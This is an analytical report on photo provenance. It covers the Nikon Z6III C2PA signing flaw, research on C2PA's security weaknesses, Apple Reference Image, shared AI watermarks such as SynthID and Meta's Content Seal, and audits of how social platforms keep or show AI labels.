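Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a serious flaw about a week later. The Z6III can combine several exposures into one picture, and the first can be a raw file already on the memory card. The camera signed the combined picture without checking where that file came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a picture combining files from two cameras passed validation even though one of the cameras could not sign.

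PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. He converted the image into Nikon's raw format, inserted the data into a file from a second Z6III that had no certificate, and used the result in multiple exposure mode. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so it had none of the flaws that a photograph of a screen might show.

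Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* suggested that Nikon could probably fix the bug simply, by having the camera refuse to sign if the first exposure was not already authenticated. It also pointed out that publicity meant Nikon had to fix the bug at once, and that bad press hurts sales.

Nikon suspended the service and later that month told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since launch. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the credentials on their pictures. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign images after the suspension. Connecting a camera to Nikon's cloud deleted its certificate, but a forger could keep the certificate by staying offline.

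Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation, and the available ones did not by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the check the default. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026, more than six months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool still accepted the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel had described it as complete in September. Another validator, Verifieddit, rejected the image, but neither tool showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

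Stout reported on 2 December 2026 that Nikon's service was still disabled, fifteen months after the company suspended it. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) had also found it disabled on 25 August.

Flaws like this do the most damage while few genuine photos are signed. If 3 in 1,000 genuine photos had a credential and 3 in 1,000 fakes had a forged one, a credential would be worthless as evidence that a photo is genuine. If 900 in 1,000 genuine photos had one and the rate of forgery stayed the same, credentials would be 300 times as common among genuine photos as among fakes.

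### The security analysis of April 2026

As well as Nikon, Golaszewski and colleagues studied the C2PA specification, several validators and the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using a mathematical model to find ways an attacker could defeat the system's stated goals. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency.

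According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA makes only two security claims, that a validator can detect tampering with the credential and that it can detect changes to the parts of the file the signature covers. They add three goals they consider essential for any provenance system. The signing device and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, different validators should give the same result, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals.

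Horshack's image exposed the most damaging weakness, which is that the specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional. The reason is privacy, since a validator that checks a certificate with an authority may reveal what someone is looking at. The specification also forbids validators from using published lists of revoked certificates, even though the team says these would protect privacy better. A forger with a stolen key can therefore keep using it after its owner has reported the theft, which defeats all five goals.

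An attacker can also replace a photo's time-stamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. This could make an old flood photo look recent, which is a common way to mislead people with a genuine picture.

The specification also lets a signer leave parts of a file outside the signature so that private details can be removed later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the photo's location outside the signature. When the researchers replaced it with a false one, the validator they tried, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without a warning.

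Some genuine files became unverifiable without any attack. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed it. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months.

The team calls C2PA a promising idea but says nobody should yet rely on it for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. It wants mandatory revocation checks, time-stamps tied to the content, signatures that cover the whole file, consistent validators, and independent audits of certified products. It says the conformance programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not inspect their code.

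Google and C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification. The researchers say version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest. C2PA's list of announcements has no reply to the study between the launch of version 2.3 in February and TikTok's promotion to the steering committee in late July.

The warning applies most to members of the public, who usually have only a validator's verdict to go on. The flaws are less of a problem inside a newsroom, where a photo editor who receives a file directly from a staff photographer can force a revocation check and call the photographer to confirm the time and place. Expired certificates and contradictory validators also leave some honestly signed photos without a valid credential, which makes a missing credential less informative.

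### Whether AI labels held back capture signing

PetaPixel argued in May 2025 that the industry had approached signing backwards. It said the Content Authenticity Initiative had begun to promote credentials as a way to identify AI images, and that the initiative's members had "basically stopped all progress" on adding them to new photos. PetaPixel had expected makers to sign all real photos, so that a photo without a credential would be suspect.

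Samsung is the best example in support of PetaPixel's view. The Galaxy S25 had the software to write C2PA credentials but added them only to AI content. The Content Authenticity Initiative still celebrated it as the first phone range with native support. Signing ordinary photos as well would probably have taken Samsung little extra effort.

PetaPixel's own reporting suggests a different explanation for the camera makers' delay. Camera makers told the site they were waiting for news publishers to adopt credentials, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support them. Camera makers would have faced this deadlock even without AI labels.

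Later events also count against the broader claim. Google began signing every Pixel 10 photo within months of the article, Canon launched its newsroom system in May 2026, and Sony opened signing to individuals in December. Nikon stopped signing because of a security flaw. The Pixel also shows that one system can do both jobs. Bray found that its credential labels a photo a "computational capture" when the phone has used no generative AI.

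The complaint therefore fits Samsung better than the industry as a whole. Some companies may still have diverted money from cameras to AI labels, but no public evidence shows how much. Even if every maker had followed PetaPixel's advice in 2025, unsigned photos would have stayed common for years because so many old phones were still in use.

### How fast new devices could raise coverage

The number of signing devices sets an upper limit on coverage, because a capture credential can't be added later if the device didn't make one. The limit can be estimated from sales and how long people keep their phones. The figures below are round assumptions chosen to show the scale, not published counts.

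If makers sell 1.25 billion smartphones a year and owners keep each one for four years, about 5 billion are in use. Suppose Google sells 12 million Pixels a year, just under 1 per cent of annual smartphone sales, and every Pixel sold in the fifteen months since the Pixel 10 came out signs its photos. This overstates the number of Pixels that sign, since shops also sold older models.

- Signing phones: 12 million × 1.25 years = 15 million.
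- Signing cameras: 100,000, each taking 20 times as many pictures as a phone, which is equivalent to 2 million phones.
- Total: 17 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.34 per cent.

So at most about 1 new photo in 300 would have a capture credential when it was taken. Metawatch found other metadata on 10.7 per cent of images on news sites. If credentials survived publication no more often than that, about 1 new photo in 2,700 would still have one when a reader saw it. Even if coverage were 34 per cent, about 100 times the capture estimate, a missing credential would raise a 10 per cent suspicion that a photo was fake only to 14.4 per cent.

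The limit would rise quickly if larger phone makers signed by default. The next table assumes that owners replace a quarter of all phones each year, and shows what share of phones in use would sign if a given share of new phones did so from now on. It leaves out phones and cameras that already sign.

| Share of new phones that sign | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
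| 1% (about the Pixel's share) | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 21% (adding a maker with a fifth of sales) | 5.25% | 10.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Samsung has about a fifth of sales, so its decision to sign only AI content affects coverage far more than Sony's licence price or Nikon's suspension. Even if Samsung signed every photo, coverage could not exceed 21 per cent unless other makers joined it. A law such as California's rule for capture devices could affect every maker at once.

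If 1 photo in 10 is fake, a photo without a credential is more likely to be fake than genuine once coverage passes 88.9 per cent. If every new phone signed and no credentials were lost, the steady replacement rate in the table would bring coverage to that level in about three and a half years. In practice, some owners replace a phone after a year, while others keep one for ten or pass it on. If a quarter of the remaining old phones went out of use each year, regardless of their age, it would take nearly eight years.

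Old photographs lower the limit further. News sites and social networks carry many genuine pictures that people took before their devices could sign. If these made up 30 per cent of the genuine photos a viewer saw, coverage could not exceed 70 per cent, even if every phone signed. A publisher can sign an archive photo today, but that credential records the publisher's claim about the photo, not its capture.

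Software updates could speed up adoption. Sony has already used them to add signing to cameras people owned, and phone makers could do the same for models with suitable secure hardware. If an update turned on signing for half of the phones in use, the share of new photos signed at capture could reach 50 per cent within months. Without updates, reaching that share would take two years if every new phone signed. Older phones might qualify only for the lower assurance level, so their credentials would be weaker evidence that a photo was real.

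## Competing provenance systems

On 9 September 2026 Apple announced Apple Reference Image, its own system for signing photos, which does not use C2PA. Several AI companies have adopted Google's SynthID watermark for their output, and Meta uses its own watermark. A photo can therefore have a valid provenance record that a viewer's software cannot read, and that viewer learns no more than if the photo had no record.

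### How Apple Reference Image works

A reference image is a second, fixed version of a photo, stored beside the ordinary editable one in the iPhone's Photos app. According to Apple (2026), the phone first creates a signed file called a secure digital negative, which Apple's servers can later develop into a viewable picture.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Sam Gregory (2026) explains that each camera sensor generates its own key pair on the production line and never releases the private key, while Apple certifies the public key. When the photographer chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state and signs the pixel values immediately after capturing them. The sensor's own firmware cannot change the values, and the phone's operating system receives them already signed. As a result, neither malicious software on the phone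 nor someone who feeds in false data downstream of the sensor can alter the picture without breaking the signature.

A separate security chip signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and digital zoom. A factory record links the two chips, so Apple can later confirm that both signatures came from the same phone.

Apple uses signed time-stamps instead of the phone's clock to establish when a photo was taken. The phone collects a time-stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this time-stamp together with the pixels, which shows that the photo is no older than the time-stamp, much as a newspaper held up in a photograph does. After the capture, the phone requests a second time-stamp, which shows that the photo existed by then. If the first dates from 14:00 and the second from 14:08, the photographer took the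 picture within those eight minutes.

The window in which a photo could have been taken is wider when the phone is offline. If a photographer's phone in a flooded town last reached Apple at 09:00 and reconnected at 21:00, the window would be twelve hours, which is still narrow enough to rule out a picture of last year's flood. According to Rechsteiner's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the lower bound if it can't verify the first time-stamp, because the feature did not exist before then.

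The photographer can keep the negative on the phone indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped. If they develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers designed so that no one, including Apple, can see the data they process. The servers check the signatures and the pairing of the two chips, and a neural network scores whether the data has the physical characteristics of real sensor output. The servers then do the minimum processing needed for a viewable picture and compress it, and Apple's signing service signs the result. Once the picture is ready, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

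Apple uses the same signature for every reference image, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. The signature combines a conventional algorithm with one designed to resist quantum computers.

Apple can also revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. It could cancel a compromised sensor's photos without revealing who took them or affecting other photos, whereas Nikon had to invalidate every certificate it had issued. As with Nikon, this protects viewers only if their software checks for revocation.

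### Who can use it

Apple Reference Image works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max, and only after the owner turns it on in the settings and then selects the mode. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* reported that the feature would be unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, owners could develop and view reference images at launch but not capture them.

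An opt-in mode on two expensive phones adds very little to coverage. Suppose these phones took 5 per cent of all new photos and their owners used Reference mode for 1 picture in 50. Then 1 new photo in 1,000 would have a signed negative, and fewer would become reference images, because the photographer has to develop each one. Even for a photo known to come from one of these phones, the likelihood ratio of a missing reference image would be only 1.02.

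The feature seems better suited to professionals who expect someone to challenge a picture, though they may not like how the images look. Rechsteiner expects reference images to look less brilliant than ordinary iPhone photos because they get only basic processing.

### Apple's objections to C2PA

Apple's main objection is that C2PA systems attach a record after capture and then certify later edits. A failure anywhere in the chain can corrupt the record without viewers being able to tell. The Nikon case supports this objection, as does the fact that validators have to trust editing programs.

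Apple's design avoids this problem by not recording edits. Cropping a reference image breaks Apple's signature, and the system keeps no signed record of the change. A newspaper editor can compare the cropped picture with the reference image, but readers can do so only if the paper publishes both. C2PA's longer chain gives attackers more points to attack, but it also covers the pictures that people see in print or online.

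Apple's objection to systems that rely on a time supplied by the device is well founded, since Canon itself warns that its cameras' clocks may be wrong. C2PA's independent time-stamps don't stop someone from signing an old picture today. Apple's lower bound on capture time would catch this if the picture were presented as a reference image.

The privacy objection is weaker. Apple says C2PA can tie a picture to the public identity of a person or device. That can happen, but C2PA dropped personal identity from its core format in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 identifies itself only as "Pixel camera". The risk depends on how each maker issues its certificates.

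Gregory has spent more than a decade arguing for signed capture, first through apps that he and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS helped build for activists, and later through work on C2PA's guiding principles. Apple briefed him before the launch. He credits Apple with the most reliable method of capture so far, with keeping trust in a picture separate from the photographer's identity, and with being able to respond when something fails. He doesn't see the new system as a reason to abandon C2PA, and he notes that C2PA manifests also either validate or don't.

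He also points out that the neural network's score is a probability, while the rest of the check gives a yes-or-no result. Apple keeps the network's workings private, which he thinks is defensible because publishing them would help forgers. If photos from one sensor drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke all of them, so an honest photographer could in principle have a whole archive revoked because of a statistical judgement.

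Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, which Gregory describes as a common attack that specialist capture apps have screened for. This is a serious omission because a photo of a screen is genuine sensor data, so a test that checks only for genuine sensor data would pass it. According to InfoQ, developers on Hacker News and Reddit made the same objection and added that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple publishes its server software so that experts can inspect it, but a photographer in danger still has to trust one company. The feature's absence from China also shows that a government can keep it from the people who might need it most.

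### Google's watermark and Meta's

AI companies are increasingly sharing watermarks. Google designed SynthID for its own models, and OpenAI has added it to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* presents the watermark as a backup for C2PA metadata, which the company still attaches.

Google's public SynthID Detector checks images, video and audio, and it can read watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reported that support for Apple's watermarks would follow. Apple's iOS 27.2 adds SynthID to images from its Image Playground app and to some photos edited with AI, according to *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026). WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) noted in November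 that the iPhone had no built-in way to read the watermark.

Companies have reason to share a watermark even with a rival. Each company that adopts SynthID makes Google's detector more useful to people who don't know which model made a picture, and gets a working detector without building one. This is an ordinary network effect, but AI companies whose customers dislike marks still have an incentive to leave their output unmarked.

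The companies also share SynthID's weaknesses, so a technique that removed the watermark from Google's images might well work on OpenAI's and Apple's. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks.

Meta has stayed outside this group. It embeds a watermark called Content Seal in every picture from Muse Image, the image generator it launched in July 2026, and offers its own tool for reading the watermark. Reuters tested the tool that month on 40 Muse images and found that it recognised all the originals but missed 55 per cent of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*). Meta replied that the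 tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

With only 40 images, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Even a 40 per cent failure rate would matter to a picture editor. If 1,000 photos included 100 fakes, all of them Muse images cropped in this way, and the tool missed 55, an unmarked photo would have a 5.8 per cent chance of being fake. Without the cropping, the chance would be zero. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90 per cent of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. That is true, but the tool caught far less than 90 per cent of the heavily cropped images in this test.

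### Rivals and complements

Whether a provenance system competes with C2PA depends on the job it does. Watermarks complement C2PA metadata because they can survive when the metadata is lost. Apple Reference Image does the same job as a C2PA capture credential, so a phone maker deciding how to sign photos would probably choose one or the other.

| System | What it supports | Relation to C2PA | Who can read it |
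|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Reference Image | That an iPhone sensor captured the picture | Rival to capture credentials | People with Apple's 2026 operating systems |
| SynthID | That AI made or altered the file | Complement | Anyone, through Google's website |
| Content Seal | That Meta's AI made the image | Complement, but a rival to SynthID | Anyone who uses Meta's preview tool |

A phone could use both Apple's method and C2PA. A signature made in the sensor could be the first entry in a C2PA history, which would combine Apple's stronger evidence of capture with a record of later edits. Neither Apple nor C2PA has announced such a combination.

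### What a split costs

When two standards do the same job but don't work together, users divide between them, and each network is smaller than a single one would have been. In the model of device makers and platforms, a platform gains 20 if every upload is signed and pays 5 to show credentials, so it needs a quarter of uploads to be signed to break even. Suppose 40 per cent of uploads are signed, half in one format and half in another. A platform that can read only one format would gain 4, which is less than the 5 it would pay, so it doesn't show credentials. If it could read both, it would gain 8 and could pay up to 3 more for software that did so.

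The split also gives device makers a reason to wait. Suppose a maker expects one of two formats to win within a year but can't tell which. Adding signing costs 3, and a maker that picks the loser has to pay 3 again, so choosing now costs 4.5 on average. A maker that waits pays 3 once but gives up a year of the private benefit of signing, which is worth 1. Waiting therefore costs 4 in total, 0.5 less than choosing now. If every maker waits, neither format wins that year, and the wait extends into a second year.

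A converter, software that lets users of one standard work with the other, can restore most of the lost network. Katz and Shapiro point out that a firm can build a converter alone, whereas a common standard requires the firms to agree. A converter is therefore useful when a firm with a large network sees no advantage in agreeing. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that Apple's approach could become a "walled-off authentication silo".

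Apple lets other companies' apps display reference images on its operating systems, so a news app on an iPhone could show both reference images and C2PA credentials. Rechsteiner reports that viewing a reference image requires a device running iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27, which excludes every Android phone and Windows computer. This access lets other apps read Apple's format but doesn't let other camera makers sign images in it.

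A converter could reach those other devices by checking Apple's signature and recording the result in a C2PA manifest. Viewers would then have to trust the converter, as readers trust a newspaper that signs its own pictures. Another drawback is that converters make a split between standards easier to tolerate, which reduces the pressure to settle on one.

A split also changes what a viewer can infer from a missing record. Suppose that 30 per cent of the editor's 900 genuine photos have a valid record from system A, another 20 per cent have one from system B, and none has both. The 100 fakes have neither.

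| The editor's app reads | Usable coverage | Genuine photos that seem unsigned | Chance that an apparently unsigned photo is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A only | 30% | 630 | 13.7% |
| System B only | 20% | 720 | 12.2% |
| Both | 50% | 450 | 18.2% |

An app that reads only A can't distinguish the 180 genuine photos signed with B from unsigned photos. If the app reads both, its coverage is the sum of the two systems' coverage, but only because no photo has both records. If every photo with a B record also had an A record, reading B would add nothing.

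Reading both systems matters more as adoption grows. When they cover 30 and 20 per cent of genuine photos, the chance that a photo with no record is fake is only a few points higher if an app reads both than if it reads one. If each covered a separate 45 per cent, that chance would be 16.8 per cent with one system and 52.6 per cent with both. Incompatibility has little effect on what a missing record implies in 2026, when nearly everything is unsigned, but it could keep a missing record from ever becoming informative, even if both standards were widely adopted.

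An app that accepts records from two provenance systems also accepts forgeries of both. Suppose 30% of genuine photos have a valid A record and another 20% have a valid B record, while 0.1% of fakes have a forged A record and another 1% have a forged B record. A record that passes as valid is then 300 times as common among genuine photos as among fakes for A, but only 20 times for B. If the app shows the same tick for both, the tick is about 45 times as common among genuine photos, and forgers will choose B because it is easier to forge. The app should therefore name the system behind each photo's record, even though most viewers would prefer a single symbol.

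### When the records disagree

Software that reads more than one kind of provenance record will sometimes find contradictions between them. Nemecek and colleagues gave each of 500 AI-generated images an invisible watermark that identified it as AI-made and a valid C2PA manifest that described only human editing. Each record passed its own check. The researchers didn't have to forge a signature or break any encryption, because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI made an image.

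Nemecek and colleagues then submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site showed the image as AI-generated when it had an honest manifest and as human-edited when it had the misleading one. In both cases the only warning was that the site did not recognise the researchers' certificate, and this warning wouldn't appear if the signer were on the trust list. The site did not check for the watermark, and the researchers knew of no working system that compared the watermark with the manifest.

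The researchers propose checking both the watermark and the manifest, and flagging any image with an AI watermark whose valid manifest doesn't mention AI. This check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory records. Three quarters of those had first gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. They also suggest that C2PA could require signing software to look for a watermark before it issues a manifest, which would prevent the contradiction.

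The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers used one strong watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. If a weaker watermark disappeared, as Content Seal often did in the Reuters test, nothing would contradict the misleading manifest. The researchers consider this more dangerous than a manifest and watermark that contradict each other. In practice, a checker would also need access to every company's detector, so the split between SynthID and Meta's watermark makes the joint check harder to run.

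Still, checking for watermarks as well as manifests is useful. Suppose 450 of the editor's 900 genuine photos have valid manifests, and so do 20 of the 100 fakes. An editor who checked only manifests would trust 470 photos, of which 4.3 per cent are fake. If watermarks exposed 15 of those 20 fakes, only 1.1 per cent of the remaining photos would be fake.

A contradiction doesn't prove a picture is fake, however. Apple's phones now add SynthID to some real photos that their owners have touched up with AI. If 45 of the 450 genuine photos had such touch-ups missing from their manifests, the joint check would flag 60 photos, three quarters of them real. Someone could also add an AI watermark to a genuine photo to discredit it, which is easier when the embedding software is public, as it is for the watermark in the experiment.

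When an image has both a manifest and an AI watermark, its likely origin depends on what the manifest records. If the manifest lists only an edit, it contains no record that a camera took the picture, and the watermark is a strong reason for doubt. If it also includes a capture credential, it is more likely that somebody altered a real photo, and the editor needs to know what changed. An untouched original, such as a C2PA camera file or one of Apple's reference images, would let the editor compare the two versions directly.

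## Whether platforms keep and show credentials

Social networks almost never show the original file of an uploaded picture. They show copies they make themselves, which usually lack the record of the picture's origin. Camera makers and AI companies have no control over this copying, which can undo the work of signing the file.

### What happens to a file on upload

A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels might take up 4 megabytes. A feed on a phone screen needs much less detail, so the platform makes several smaller copies. A copy 1,080 pixels wide has about 7 per cent of the original's pixels. The platform then re-encodes each copy, compressing it again, often in a different format from the camera's. Videos go through much the same process, with extra versions for slow connections. Smaller files load faster, use less mobile data and cost the platform less to store and send.

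Re-encoding produces a new file that lacks the old metadata unless an engineer has arranged to copy it across. Many platforms also delete metadata on purpose to protect their users. Phone photos often contain the GPS position where they were taken, which could show strangers where someone lives.

A platform can delete the location from ordinary metadata and keep the photographer's name. Few tools can do the same with a signed manifest, so the easiest way to avoid publishing a user's location is to delete the whole manifest.

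Copying the manifest to each resized copy would not work either, since each copy needs its own signature. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore signing each copy themselves. They also recommend letting users download the complete manifest, which would be easier because a platform could store it separately from the copies in the feed.

### Recovering a lost manifest

A checking program can use a watermark to recover a lost manifest if the signing tool hid an identifying number in the pixels and stored a copy of the manifest in a registry under that number. The program reads the number, fetches the copy, verifies its signature and compares its hash with the file's.

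Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence each possible result of such a check deserves. They assumed that an AI company had generated and signed the image on secure servers, using a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. Each can match, fail or be unavailable, and their analysis covers 60 combinations. Only 20 justify high confidence that the file is exactly the one the company signed.

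| What the checking program finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attached manifest whose hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| No matching attached manifest, but a watermark that leads to a stored one whose hash matches | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | 10 | Low |
| No usable manifest or watermark, but a fingerprint match | 18 | Lowest |
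| None of these | 12 | None |

A watermarked picture downloaded from a social network would normally fall in the third row. The watermark survives resizing and leads to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The program cannot determine whether the platform shrank the picture or somebody replaced a face in it. Young and colleagues advise showing such results to forensic investigators but not to the public, who might trust them too much. A watermark therefore restores full confidence only if the manifest was removed and the rest of the file stayed the same.

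A platform can avoid this problem by checking the file when it arrives, while it still has the original bytes, and showing the result beside its own smaller copies. Viewers would have to trust the platform's result, as LinkedIn's users already do, but they would get a high-confidence check.

The 60 combinations are not equally common, and Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no result until more companies use C2PA. Their high-confidence cases also assume online signing on secure servers, and they say an ordinary camera working offline cannot offer the same assurance without secure hardware. There is also no shared registry to search, and they leave open whether a central one or a network of separate ones would work better. They warn that attackers can use a public watermark reader to test changes to a picture until the reader no longer finds the mark.

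### What the audits found

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it contained a manifest naming OpenAI. They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. It used the label "Altered or synthetic content", which does not mention AI, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

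One clip is too little to show how often each platform labels AI content. The platforms' promises also differed, since TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use content credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. The removal of the manifest is stronger evidence, because a platform's software processes every upload in much the same way.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published a larger test on 23 October 2025. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok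 did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the improvement came from Google attaching C2PA metadata more consistently, and some may reflect a different mix of files, since the first test included TikTok's own tool.

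In October 2026 Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI content, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. According to Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, its software flagged 3,379 files, about 1 in 11, as containing AI media, and only two of them disclosed it. These figures imply a sample of about 37,000 files. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the genuine files, about half of its flags would be false alarms, but roughly 1,600 AI files would remain, and at most two of them had a disclosure.

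This result is hard to reconcile with Meta's rules. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that since 1 June Meta has scanned every advertisement and automatically labelled AI-made images and video, and advertisers cannot opt out. Meta's scan may miss most AI advertisements, many of those in the sample may have run before June, or the labels may appear somewhere Resemble AI did not look.

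Viewers who get no label from a platform can turn to AI companies' checking tools, which new laws require the companies to offer. Meta and TikTok were among those that launched detectors in the summer of 2026, according to EBU Spotlight, a verification project of the European Broadcasting Union. Indicator and WITNESS looked for tools from thirteen companies that August. They found only six and fooled all but one.

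### Why platforms miss marks that are present

The IPTC traced many of the failures in March to incompatible formats. Its metadata standard has a Digital Source Type field, which software can use to mark a picture as made by AI. Meta's generator writes this field into ordinary, unsigned metadata. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put it inside a C2PA manifest, and they follow different versions of the specification.

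| Platform | Reads C2PA manifests | Reads the IPTC field | AI content it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | No | All of OpenAI's and Google's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes | OpenAI's and Meta's |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Yes | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best platforms in the March test, each scored 67 per cent because each missed one of the three generators. Pinterest missed Google's images because its software could not interpret the more complex statements in Google's manifests. A platform that read manifests as well as LinkedIn and the IPTC field as well as Pinterest would have labelled nearly everything in the test. This supports the view of Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, who told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

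Format explains only part of Instagram's score. If Meta's tools made a third of the 105 images, Instagram labelled fewer than half of those. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the result. For example, a phone app might compress a picture and drop its metadata before sending it, so the platform never receives the mark.

The IPTC recommends that AI companies write the mark in both a manifest and the ordinary metadata field, so that more platforms will find it. But anyone can edit the ordinary field, which makes it easy to pass off a real photo as AI-made. Young and colleagues want platforms to distinguish unsigned metadata from signed records. Writing both is still sensible if platforms treat the unsigned field as a reason to look further and give more weight to a valid manifest.

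Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform could, for example, use the data to detect spam and get much of the benefit without changing what viewers see.

### Reasons to label

Instagram says it labels AI content because people who see realistic content want to know whether AI made it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in July that such content should carry a label but that users would not get a switch to turn the content off, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*. TikTok, by contrast, lets people choose how much AI content appears in their feed. A filter gives a platform a stronger reason to recognise AI content reliably, because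 a user who has asked to see less of it will notice when the filter fails.

Advertisers also have an interest in labels, since they don't want their products to appear beside deceptive posts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X's head of brand safety presented the platform's planned AI labels at a brand safety conference in New York in November. The head of the advertising company Billo argues in Gupta (2026), *AI content is about to get labelled, watermarked and scrutinised on TikTok*, that TikTok's campaign against AI spam is mainly meant to protect ad performance. He works in advertising, but his explanation is plausible because platforms earn most of their money from ads.

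Some platforms have already removed popular content for similar reasons. Compare the Cloud reports that YouTube closed 16 channels in January 2026 under its policy on "inauthentic" content. Together, the channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

Regulation is adding pressure. A California law, for example, will require large platforms to detect and disclose provenance data from January 2027. David Evan Harris, who helped write that law, told Indicator that its March results showed voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His role gave him an obvious interest in that conclusion, but both of Indicator's audits found that platforms mostly failed to label AI content as they had promised, at a time when they faced few consequences for failing.

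### Reasons to hold back

A platform that reads credentials has to pay to parse several versions of the C2PA specification, check signatures and revocations on every upload, design a label and handle complaints about it. These costs begin at once, while the benefit depends on how many uploads carry credentials.

Labels may also make posts less engaging, and platforms make money by keeping people's attention. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. This comparison probably overstates how much an AI label reduces engagement, because the human-made label may have raised it. To measure that effect, a platform would need to compare AI-labelled posts with unlabelled ones.

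Companies that make AI tools have a further conflict of interest. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, notes that Meta invests heavily in AI and has built its chatbot into Instagram and Facebook. Meta therefore has good reason to reassure users about AI content without discouraging them from making it. In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach content credentials to images and videos from its own AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

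The most public setback for labels came from mislabelled posts. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts across its platforms. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study Meta submitted, the label also appeared on content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported that many Photoshop tools could trigger it even when AI had not touched 99 per cent of the picture.

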